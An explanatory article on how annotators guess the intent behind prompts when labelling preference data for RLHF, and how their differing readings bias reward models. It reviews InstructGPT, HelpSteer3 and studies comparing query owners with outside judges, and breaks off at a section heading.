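# How well annotators infer the intent behind a prompt, and what their differing interpretations do to preference data

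## What does an annotator have to guess?

Preference data record which of two language model responses a person judged better. Developers use them to make models follow instructions, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to write responses that the second one scores highly. A program can check the answer instead for arithmetic, or for code that comes with tests, but no program can check whether a story is engaging. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives that as a reason for building a large human-labelled dataset at the chipmaker NVIDIA, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists for annotation at the time.

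The annotator usually did not write the prompt. The prompt author's intent is what that person wanted from the response, including the task, its limits, its purpose and its reader. The annotator has only the words of the prompt, and must form an interpretation of the author's intent before they can sensibly judge which response is better. A judgement is a first-party label if it comes from the prompt author and a third-party label if it comes from anyone else.

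### One preference pair, from prompt to score

Many prompts come from chat logs. Wang and colleagues took theirs from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that ends in April 2023, and WildChat-1M, a log of a million conversations that ends in April 2024. Annotation began in August 2024, by which time annotators could not ask the people who wrote the prompts what they had meant.

Other prompts were not written by someone who needed an answer. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, the annotation vendor Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts, and templates generated the rest. Annotators of such prompts have no real user's intent to infer, so they can at most estimate what a person typing those words would typically want.

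Two models then answer the prompt, and the annotator gets the conversation so far together with both responses. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the annotator rated the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The annotator did not learn who had written the prompt, or why. When a conversation included earlier replies from ChatGPT, Wang and colleagues replaced them with new ones from their own set of models to keep ChatGPT's text out of the data, and annotators saw only the replacements. If a user had written "shorter, please", the annotator would not see the reply that the user found too long, and would have to judge the request against one the user never read.

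Missing facts of this kind can reverse a judgement. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the asker lives. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They think many preference queries, "perhaps most", ask for a non-basic judgement. This is an opinion rather than a count, but it is easy to think of more examples.

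A pipeline can give annotators more than the prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators see the query, the candidate responses, some reference notes and an analysis of the query's intent written by the language model being trained. Everyone therefore starts from the same interpretation, but if the model has misread the query, the annotators may well misread it in the same way.

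Once the labels are in, the developers merge them where several people judged the same pair. Majority vote is the standard way, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverging Preferences*. The merged labels go to the reward model, the model that learns to score responses. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

`P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)`

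Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces responses and the reward model's scores determine which ones training makes more likely.

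The reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so it has no information about how the annotator understood the prompt. If two annotators read the prompt differently and each chooses sensibly under their own reading, their labels contradict each other, and the fitted score falls somewhere between the scores the two readings would produce.

### What OpenAI asked of the InstructGPT labellers

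OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF. It explicitly told them to "do their best to infer the intent" behind each prompt, meaning what its author wanted, and to skip any input whose task was very unclear (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model's training set held 33,207 prompts. Customers had typed about 80% of them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and the contractors had written the rest.

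The instructions for the project's final evaluations, which the paper prints in part, describe what this inference should involve. A helpful output follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It does not take "football" to mean American football. It also does not invent circumstances. For example, a polite reply to an email should not claim that the sender is free next weekend, though an email to Socrates may include whatever invented details it needs. If an instruction is too confusing, asking for clarification counts as helpful. For borderline cases, the labeller should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task. Under that last rule, the labeller is no longer estimating what a stranger wanted but consulting their own taste.

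Skipping removed the worst prompts, but many unclear ones remained. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous, and 8.0% in its validation set. In the test set, where the form had a different field, they marked 7.9% as "intent unclear". These figures probably underestimate the share of prompts that people could read in more than one way, because labellers flag a prompt only when they notice a second reading, so they don't flag one they have confidently misread.

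Ouyang and colleagues had trouble with missing context elsewhere too. They initially asked labellers to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They also explicitly acknowledge the central problem, that the labellers were not the users and so could misread what a user intended, but they did not measure how often this happened.

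Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (± 1.5). A separate group of held-out labellers, who came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (± 1.3). For comparison, they cite 73% (± 4) agreement between researchers in an earlier project on summaries. They also split the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and had it predict the choices of the fifth. It was right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers it had trained on. They take this as evidence that the model generalises to other labellers, which seems fair. It does not show whether the model generalises to users, because all the labellers worked from the bare prompt, and a misreading they shared would raise these figures.

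The way the work was organised also increased the effect of each guess. A labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and for cost reasons only one contractor labelled most comparisons. A single misreading could therefore add up to 36 mutually consistent pairs to the data, with no second labeller's ranking to check them against.

Raw percentages of agreement are hard to judge, since two people who toss coins agree on half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

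`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks the first response half the time, chance alone would give 50 agreements, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6. If each instead picks the first response in 90 of the 100 pairs, chance would give 82 agreements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and the same 80 agreements yield a kappa of about −0.1, slightly worse than chance. Assuming even odds and no ties, the two InstructGPT agreement rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

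HelpSteer3-Preference reports a much higher kappa, 0.89, using a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. But Wang and colleagues computed it after filtering. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. If three annotators answer −2 and two answer +2, the filter deletes the two +2 labels and the remaining labels are unanimous. If those two annotators had read the prompt differently, the filtered data would not show it. Zhang and colleagues found weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 on the unfiltered labels of two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the rating formats are not identical.

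### Accurate by whose standard?

Kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other. Checking whether a label is accurate requires a standard outside the annotators. That standard could be the prompt author's own judgement, the specification the system's designers had in mind, or what typical users want when they send such a prompt, regardless of what this author wanted.

These standards roughly match three roles that Coyne (2026) distinguishes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. In the role he calls extension, annotators answer as the designers would if they had the time, so the designers' specification is the standard. Designers can test annotators against their own labels (gold labels), and they have no reason not to overrule an annotator they disagree with.

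When annotation serves as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers cannot simply decide. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. Coyne does not discuss the intent behind a prompt as a separate case, but it fits here, because what one prompt author wanted is a fact about that person and what typical users want is a fact about a population. Agreement is a good sign when there is one fact to find. But if 40% of users want one thing and 60% another, an even-handed pool of annotators should split in about that proportion, and unanimity would be a sign that something had gone wrong. Coyne therefore advises against using either agreement statistics or gold labels when the target is a population's preferences.

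When annotators serve as an authority, their answers settle a question because they are a representative group, like a small legislature. That role may suit deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on a disputed election. It is poorly suited to guessing intent, because being representative may entitle a panel to decide how a system should behave but gives it no special knowledge of what a stranger meant by an eleven-word prompt.

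Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, with good reason, because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". But those researchers wanted labellers to work out what the user wanted. Coyne says that when designers want to track an outside standard, they should select annotators for their ability to track it, not for being attuned to the designers. Ouyang and colleagues selected labellers partly on agreement with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The researchers had not written the customers' prompts either, so their own rankings were also third-party labels. The screening could therefore find people who read prompts as OpenAI's researchers did, which helps with users' intent only as far as the researchers read the prompts correctly.

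Coyne cites Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as an example of the evidence role, because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. He warns of "fragmentation" when instructions leave the role open. Some annotators try to follow company policy, some report their own sense of what is helpful, and others think of community standards, so the reward model is trained on a mixture of these judgments. He suggests that this may explain part of the low agreement reported in the literature. He offers no measurement, but if he is right, annotators can disagree about which question they are answering before they interpret the prompt.

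The prompt author's own judgement is the natural standard for what the prompt meant, but the author may still miss errors in the answer. For example, a patient knows what she was asking but may not notice that the answer gives the wrong dose.

### Variance and bias

Pitis and colleagues supply a formal picture of the guess. A user has an intent and chooses a prompt to express it. The prompt specifies the intent only in part. An annotator infers an intent from the prompt and then picks a response with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for that intent. Write x for the prompt, z for a reading of it and q(z|x) for the share of annotators who adopt that reading. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A is then

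`P(A over B | x) = Σ_z q(z|x) · P(A over B | x, z)`

that is, for each reading, the share of annotators who adopt it times the chance that someone with that reading picks A, summed over all readings. Now let p(z|x) be the share of prompt authors who mean z when they send x. Put p in the place of q, and the same sum gives the share of authors who would have picked A themselves.

Interpretation variance is the spread of q, or how much annotators differ in what they take the prompt to ask. Interpretation bias is a consistent gap between q, the readings annotators adopt, and p, the intents authors have. Either can occur without the other.

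Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a prompt from a preference dataset. PostgreSQL is a database program. Response A introduces itself in the first person as a robust and scalable server, while response B imitates the program's command line and waits for input. A suits a prompt author who wants a character to talk to, and B suits one who wants to practise database commands. The prompt is underspecified because it fits two reasonable intents that call for different responses.

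Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of annotators think the author wants a character, 40% of authors do, and everyone picks the response that suits their reading. Then 70% of labels favour A, while only 40% of authors would, a bias of 30 percentage points. Two randomly chosen annotators read the prompt differently 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which is one way to express the variance.

A cautious developer might respond by collecting more labels per pair and taking the majority. This is what happens:

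| Annotators per pair | Chance that the majority picks A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |

A majority of five prompt authors would pick A only 32% of the time. Adding annotators averages out the luck of who gets the prompt but keeps the pool's usual reading, which in this example is the minority intent, so the majority label is more likely to be wrong. If many prompts behaved like this one, a reward model that fitted single labels exactly would score A about 0.85 above B, since logistic(0.85) is 70%. Fitted to majorities of five, it would score A about 1.64 above B. Fitted to single labels from the prompt authors, it would score A 0.41 below B.

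If the annotators had split 40 to 60, as the prompt authors do, the variance would be slightly larger, the bias would be zero, and a majority vote would favour the response that most prompt authors want. If every annotator had thought of the talking character, they would agree completely, but the bias would be 60 points. Agreement statistics reflect variance but cannot detect bias, because they compare annotators only with each other and not with the prompt authors.

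The labels alone don't reveal q either. If one annotator in ten mistakenly chooses the response that doesn't suit their reading, the share of labels for A falls from 70% to 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A developer who sees 66% could equally explain it by 66% of annotators holding one reading and making no mistakes, or by all of them reading the prompt the same way and about a third preferring the other response as a matter of taste. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic from random variation. The causes it lists include missing context, underspecified tasks, personality, fatigue and unclear guidelines. In the formula, differences in interpretation belong in q, and whatever makes people with the same reading choose differently belongs in P(A over B | x, z).

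The formula averages votes, which don't record how much better one response is than the other. Pitis and colleagues instead average the value of each response under each intent, and the two averages can favour different responses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A is better by 1 point under a reading that 70% of people hold and worse by 3 points under the reading of the other 30%. A gets about 53% of the votes, but the average difference in value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. In this case, even if annotators' readings matched the prompt writers' intents exactly, most votes would go to the response that serves those writers worse on average.

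Pitis and colleagues also show that a reward model's error is at most the error in comparing the responses once the context is known plus the error in inferring the context. The second term weights each context by the difference between the model's scores for the two responses in that context. The effect of a wrong guess therefore depends on the pair of responses as well as on the prompt. If both responses to the PostgreSQL prompt had imitated a command line and one had printed garbage, annotators with either reading would have rejected that one, and the 30-point bias would not have affected the label.

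## How often do outside judges recover what the asker wanted?

To check whether an annotator has understood a prompt, researchers have to ask the person who wrote it. Much of this research concerns web search, where companies have long paid assessors to judge results for strangers' queries, which puts them in much the same position as annotators of chatbot responses. Other studies have compared outsiders with the people who wrote social media posts and with the users of a conversational search service. None of these studies had prompt writers and paid annotators judge the same pairs of chatbot responses, so their figures apply to preference data only by analogy.

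### Query owners and strangers

Google cannot track down the people behind the queries in its logs and ask them to judge results, so Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected queries from the judges themselves. Seven times over 19 weeks, they invited a large pool of paid US assessors to look through their Google search history and submit one query they had typed for personal reasons. This gave them 23,530 queries with known owners.

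They then ran six experiments over seven weeks. An assessor saw a query with two lists of ten search results side by side, and either picked "the side you would prefer if you were the user issuing the query" or stated no preference. Each query went to its owner and to five randomly chosen assessors from the same pool. The screen didn't show owners which queries were theirs, so they could recognise them only from memory.

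To score the choices, Chouldechova and Mease needed pairs in which one list was better than the other. They assumed that Google's ranking is better, on average, than any reshuffled version, and made the worse lists for the first five experiments by degrading a ranking in various ways. In Experiment 5 they removed the third word of the query, so the worse list for "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" was what Google returned for "Chase Freedom double warranty". Choosing the better list scored +1, no preference scored 0 and choosing the worse list scored −1.

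Owners had the higher average score in all five of these experiments. The difference was small throughout, and statistically significant only in Experiments 1, 2 and 5. Average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and the owners' lead from 0.003 to 0.049. A lead of 0.049 would result from about 5 in every 100 assessors moving from "no preference" to the better list, or half that number moving from the worse list to the better one.

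Owners chose the better list more often than non-owners in both experiments. In Experiment 1, they were undecided less often but chose the worse list about as often. In Experiment 5, they were undecided about as often but chose the worse list less often. One possible reason is that a missing word can change the subject of a query, and someone who doesn't know why the word was there can easily prefer the wrong results.

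Even a small lead saves labels. With one judgement per query, the number of assessors needed to show that one list is better on average is

`n > (1.96 × standard deviation of scores / mean score)²`

The mean score is in the denominator and squared, so a modest rise in it reduces the number considerably. Chouldechova and Mease worked out the minimum for each experiment:

| Experiment | Better list | Worse list | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Saving |
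|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's results 1 and 12–20 | Results 1 and 42–50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Top ten | Top ten with two results from places 2–5 swapped with two from places 6–10 | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Top ten | Results 11 and 12 inserted in second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Results 1 and 12–20 | The same with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | Top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

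In Experiment 2, 191 owners gave as much statistical power as 322 non-owners because the owners' mean score was about 30% higher relative to the spread of their scores (the square root of 322/191 is 1.30).

The table rests on the assumption that enough non-owners would together reach the owners' verdict, which apparently did not hold in Experiment 6. It compared two real versions of Google's search algorithm, and nobody knew beforehand which was better. Earlier assessors had rated the change fairly negatively, while the behaviour of live users was much closer to neutral. The non-owners in Experiment 6 also rated it negatively, but the owners were neutral, in line with the live users, and the difference between the two groups was significant. This looks like interpretation bias, and hiring more non-owners would only have made Google more confident in a verdict that its users did not share.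 However, Chouldechova and Mease did not reveal what the change was, so, as they admit, readers cannot check the argument. They also picked this case because the earlier evidence about it was contradictory, so the result does not show how common such cases are.

"Accuracy" in the first five experiments means choosing the list that is better on average, whether or not the query's owner preferred it. An owner with an unusual need who rightly preferred the other list was marked wrong. The experiments therefore don't measure how many queries the non-owners misread, and they may understate how much it helps owners to know what they were looking for.

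Memory could have the opposite effect, because owners had already seen Google's results for their queries. In Experiments 2, 3 and 5, the better list was Google's top ten, which may have looked familiar to them. Experiment 1 avoids this problem because both lists differed from Google's page in every place after the first. The owners' lead in that experiment was about 0.04, one of the larger leads, so memory is unlikely to explain all of their advantage.

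The queries were probably also easier to understand than most. Assessors chose which ones to submit, and Chouldechova and Mease had encouraged them to leave out anything highly personal. Spelling errors were about half as common as in a random sample of US queries. Many assessors never completed their tasks, which left between 39% and 55% of the queries usable in each experiment. The lists also weren't personalised. Chouldechova and Mease expected a much larger gap for personalised results, perhaps large enough to make non-owners' judgements useless for many experiments. The same would seem to apply to a chatbot that remembers its user's earlier conversations.

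### Wrong labels and correct rankings

An older result suggests that none of this matters much. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, run by the US standards institute NIST. Its assessors traditionally invent a topic, describe what they are looking for, and judge the documents that the systems return, so they are the first party. NIST slides describe three independent sets of judgements for one set of topics: one by each topic's primary assessor and two by other people, with 14 assessors in total. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, reports that the judgements differed substantially, yet the ranking of the systems hardly depended on whose judgements she used.

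The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. NIST gives a mean tau of 0.938, so about 97% of pairs of systems kept their order. The results were similar for different types of assessor, and whether one person or a group made the judgements.

Outside assessors can misjudge individual queries and still rank two systems correctly, because an evaluation averages over many queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system X satisfies the query's author on 60% of queries and system Y on 50%, and that assessors are wrong 30% of the time whichever system they are judging. X then appears to satisfy the author on 54% of queries (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and Y on 50%. The errors reduce X's lead from ten points to four, but X is still ahead.

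Now suppose that the assessors tend to misread the queries in a particular way, and that Y's bad results fit that misreading, so the assessors accept 45% of them instead of 30%. Y then appears to satisfy 57.5% of authors (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.45) and overtakes X. More queries would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Averaging preserves the ranking when errors affect all systems alike, but errors that favour one system can change it.

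Voorhees's outside assessors also had much more information than an annotator with a bare prompt. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) report in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that a topic in her data had a title of 2.6 words on average, a description of about 20 words, and a narrative of about 65 words that set out what should count as relevant. Misreadings of the topic were therefore less likely to account for much of the disagreement.

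Expertise matters as well. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. Gold judges were task experts who had created the topics, silver judges were task experts who had not created them, and bronze judges were not experts and had not created the topics. Agreement between the groups was low, and the scores and rankings of search systems shifted slightly but consistently with the choice of judge. Chouldechova and Mease note that the gold judges agreed more with the silver judges than with the bronze ones. They also cite work by Kinney and colleagues on programming and biomedical queries, in which generalists paid too much attention to whether the query's keywords stood out on the page. Some of a topic author's advantage therefore seems to be knowledge of the field, which AI developers can get by hiring specialists, though a specialist still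 doesn't know what a particular stranger wanted the answer for.

Parry and colleagues checked whether the old result still holds for a newer collection, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Its 43 queries average about eight words and have no descriptions, which makes them more like prompts. Eight academics who work on search judged the documents again on a four-point scale, with two academics assigned to each query. Neither they nor the original assessors had written the queries, so the study compares outsiders with other outsiders. Overlap, the share of judgements in common, was 0.15, compared with around 0.4 in Voorhees's data, although part of the drop comes from using four grades instead of two. Systems still ranked similarly under the two sets of judgements, with a tau of 0.897.

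The annotators also wrote down what they thought each query was for. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. The other marked nearly every document as irrelevant, because they imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and only needed the link between the two conditions. Kappa for this query was 0.06. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators thought the person wanted to know how far the airport is from the city, but kappa was still only 0.08 because they disagreed about how much credit a partial answer deserved.

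The overall ranking was stable and keyword-based systems mostly kept their places, but systems that used a large language model to order the results, or were trained to imitate such a system, moved much more. GPT-4o fell significantly in rank under the new labels when it reordered the results of a keyword search, while RankZephyr, another system in this group, often rose. Parry and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o fell because it is sensitive to the order in which it receives documents, so its fall may have little to do with how anyone read the queries.

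Parry and colleagues worry more generally that developers have used the same 43 queries so often that their systems may have adapted to the original assessors' opinions. To find a realistic ceiling, the researchers treated the new annotators like search systems and scored them against the original labels. The annotators reached about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure that equals 1 when the top ten results are in the best possible order. The best systems were already at 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may be fitting the original assessors' opinions instead of getting better at search.

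Developers who use preference labels to compare two chatbots over thousands of prompts can expect some of the protection that Voorhees found. They can expect much less when they train on the labels, because a reward model learns from individual pairs. Training also fits a model to one group's opinions far more directly than repeated testing on the same benchmark does.

### What searchers told Bing

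*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes first-party labels, meaning labels from the searchers themselves, collected by Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They cover about 2.5 million pairs of search results, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries, for which the searcher's preference was known. Employees and contractors supplied many of the labels during their normal searching, and members of the public supplied others. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or close to the time of the search, with the whole results page in front of them.

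Thomas and colleagues used these labels to test four kinds of outside judge:

| Judge | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers, with minimal training | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 |
| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers who work on search metrics | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

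They give only relative figures, but these limit how accurate typical crowd workers could have been. If +28% means 1.28 times as accurate, typical crowd workers agreed with the searcher on at most 78% of pairs, since 1.28 × 78% is about 100%. Guessing would get 50%. They therefore misjudged at least about one pair in five, and a good part of that error was avoidable, because better-trained and better-supervised people did markedly better at the same task.

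Some of these errors are systematic. People who type the name of a website often want to go to that site. Thomas and colleagues point out that if assessors don't realise this, they won't give a search engine credit for finding it. Collecting more labels from the same assessors will repeat the mistake, as with the majority votes on the PostgreSQL prompt.

Absolute figures exist for TREC-Robust, a public collection from 2004 whose assessors had written the topics themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Damessie and colleagues in which outsiders rejudged 120 of its documents. Crowd workers' agreement with the topic authors' labels ranged from a kappa of 0.24 to 0.52, and people working in a controlled laboratory reached 0.58. On a different sample, an in-house version of GPT-4 scored between 0.20 and 0.64, depending on which of 32 prompts it received. When Thomas and colleagues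 reworded the best of these prompts in 42 ways without changing the task, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

GPT-4's win over the humans at Bing is now dated, since Bing has used language models for most of its offline measurements since late 2022 and much stronger models have appeared. The comparison also favoured GPT-4. Thomas and colleagues tried various prompts and kept the one whose labels best matched the searchers', so the GPT-4 figure is the best of several results, while the figure for typical crowd workers is an average over a large pool. The test queries also came with descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that labels would be less accurate for queries taken straight from a running search engine, which have no such descriptions. Preference datasets usually lack them too.

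The same researchers also warn that labels from a language model may favour search systems that use language models themselves, and that a system optimised for such labels may adapt to the labelling model's quirks. They saw no sign of this at Bing, where the model's labels were closer to the searchers' own than any other outside judge's were. They also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the new labels, with everything else unchanged, produced about six months' worth of improvement at once. If that is right, the crowd workers' errors had been holding the search engine back, even though those errors may have done little harm to comparisons between systems.

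### What the authors of posts felt

In a more recent study, language models also matched writers' own labels better than other people did, but neither did well. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded, also labelled the posts.

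Kappa with the authors' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Li and colleagues also calculated precision (the share of the emotions a judge named that the author had named too), recall (the share of the author's emotions that the judge found) and F1, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect judge. These are the averages over the categories:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
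|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Even people similar to the author found fewer than a third of the emotions the author had reported. The language models did better almost entirely because they found more of these emotions, not because they were more precise. For at least half of the posts, a majority vote among the three dissimilar annotators included none of the author's emotions, probably in part because three people choosing freely from 28 categories often have no majority for any of them.

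Accuracy depended heavily on how explicit the post was. Outsiders almost always recognised an author's joy when the post contained "happy", and gratitude when it contained "thank you". They did badly when the words gave few clues, as when an author introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit replies were also difficult because annotators could not see the rest of the discussion. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made hardly any practical difference.

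Intent is probably easier to infer than emotion. An asker has a reason to be clear because they want someone to act on the prompt, while someone posting about a dove has no need to state their feelings. Choosing between two responses is also simpler than choosing from 28 emotion categories. The low scores also depend on the writers' labels for their own posts, some of which Li and colleagues thought looked spurious but kept because nobody else can say what a writer felt. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often annotators misread prompts. The effect of explicit wording seems more likely to carry over to prompts, which suggests that annotators will make more errors on prompts that leave more unsaid.

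### Users of a conversational search service

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, studied the setting most like a chatbot. They recruited 51 university students and staff to bring their own questions to a Chinese-language search assistant, played by 25 other people who looked things up and typed the replies. They kept 1,131 dialogues. After each dialogue, the user graded every reply and the whole dialogue from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied. Nine outsiders, in groups of three, later read and graded the dialogues. They were told to put themselves in the user's position as far as possible.

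When all three outside judges gave a dialogue the same grade, the user had given that grade in 62% of cases. The figure rises to 91% if grades 3 and 4 count as the same, so unanimous judges could usually tell whether the user was satisfied but often misjudged how satisfied.

Outside judges were much less reliable when they disagreed. If two gave one grade and the third gave another, the user's own grade matched the two in 48% of dialogues, the third in 37%, and neither in 15%. Counting grades 3 and 4 as the same changes these figures to 68%, 22% and 11%. A majority vote therefore discards the correct grade fairly often, and Chu and colleagues concluded that it may not suit this kind of data. A filter that deletes outlying labels, like the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, would have the same drawback if annotators' errors in reading prompts follow a similar pattern.

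The outsiders then reconsidered the grades they had disagreed about, first alone, then with the others' grades in view, and finally in a meeting. Kappa for the grades of whole dialogues rose from −0.13 to 0.96. Chu and colleagues also took pairs of dialogues that the same user had graded differently and checked whether the outsiders ranked them in the same order as the user. They did so for 77% of pairs before the revisions and 72% after the meeting by one way of counting, and for 71% both times by another. The outsiders had become almost unanimous without getting any better at telling which dialogue the user preferred, a real case of the problem with agreement statistics that the invented PostgreSQL figures illustrate.

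For single replies, the outsiders matched the user's order in about 74% of pairs at the start. This figure may not show how often annotators choose the response that a prompt's author would have chosen, because the situations differ. The replies in a pair came from different points in a user's conversations, so the outsiders were not choosing between two answers to the same question. They could also read everything the user said later in the dialogue, including complaints and corrections, which an annotator who sees a single prompt cannot. But some of the errors may have come from users who applied the scale in their own way or rated inconsistently, rather than from outsiders misreading what users wanted.

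Chu and colleagues examined 33 dialogues in which the user's and the outsiders' satisfaction ratings were at least two grades apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied. Eight of these users gave no reason, eight said the replies were too short to contain enough useful information, and three said they were too long. Others found the assistant one-sided, out of date or, in one case, too aggressive. Two users were unhappy because the assistant had taken too long to reply, which would be hard for anyone to work out from the text alone.

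## Do annotators agree on what a prompt is asking for?

Comparing how two people read the same prompts is much easier than tracking down whoever wrote them. Annotators who agree can both be wrong, but their rate of agreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If two people put a prompt in different categories and only one category is right, at least one of them is wrong. Two annotators who agree on 80 of 100 prompts can therefore average at most 90% accuracy, which they reach if both are right on those 80 and one of them is right on each of the other 20.

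### Sorting prompts into categories

The simplest task is to name the type of request. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands. Two of the researchers, who saw only the text of the prompts, sorted them by main intent: creating code, restructuring it, debugging, understanding existing code, connecting systems, version control, testing, or "other".

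The two annotators revised their instructions until they agreed on ten trial items, then labelled 90 more prompts independently. They chose the same category for 68 of them (76%, kappa 0.709), so their average accuracy was at most 88%. Conditions favoured agreement, because the annotators had developed the categories themselves. The categories also leave out most of what someone comparing two responses needs to know. For example, an annotator who knows only that a prompt is labelled "Debug" can't tell whether the developer wants a quick patch or an explanation of what went wrong.

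Agreement was similar for a very different kind of prompt. On the social network X, users can tag the AI assistant Grok in a public conversation and ask it something. For *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), two research assistants sorted 500 of these requests into nine intents, including verification ("Is this true?"), content understanding ("Explain this post"), debate and humour, with a kappa of 0.673. The annotators had the surrounding conversation and any attached images, which should have made the intent clearer. They also had Grok's reply, which may have drawn them both towards Grok's interpretation.

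Practice can make agreement look better than it would be on new prompts. For *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025), researchers labelled messages that students on an artificial intelligence course had sent to ChatGPT, using both broad and specific categories:

| Stage | Kappa, broad categories | Kappa, specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, after revising the instructions together | 0.910 | 0.788 |
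| Four annotators | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| The same four on new messages, without further discussion | 0.578 | 0.538 |

The researchers attribute the final drop to new messages that fit more than one label. Annotators of preference data work in conditions closer to those in the last row, because they constantly see new prompts and rarely get to discuss them.

Some prompts contain no clear request. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether each of 300 conversations from WildChat, one of the sources of HelpSteer3-Preference, had been completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of only 0.25. Most of the disagreements came from conversations without a concrete task, such as one in which the user writes "Hi" and the model asks what it can do. Both researchers presumably understood the greeting, but they disagreed about whether answering it completed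 a task. The sample was balanced across the three categories using a language model's labels, so it had a much larger share of incomplete conversations than WildChat as a whole.

### Writing the intent in a sentence

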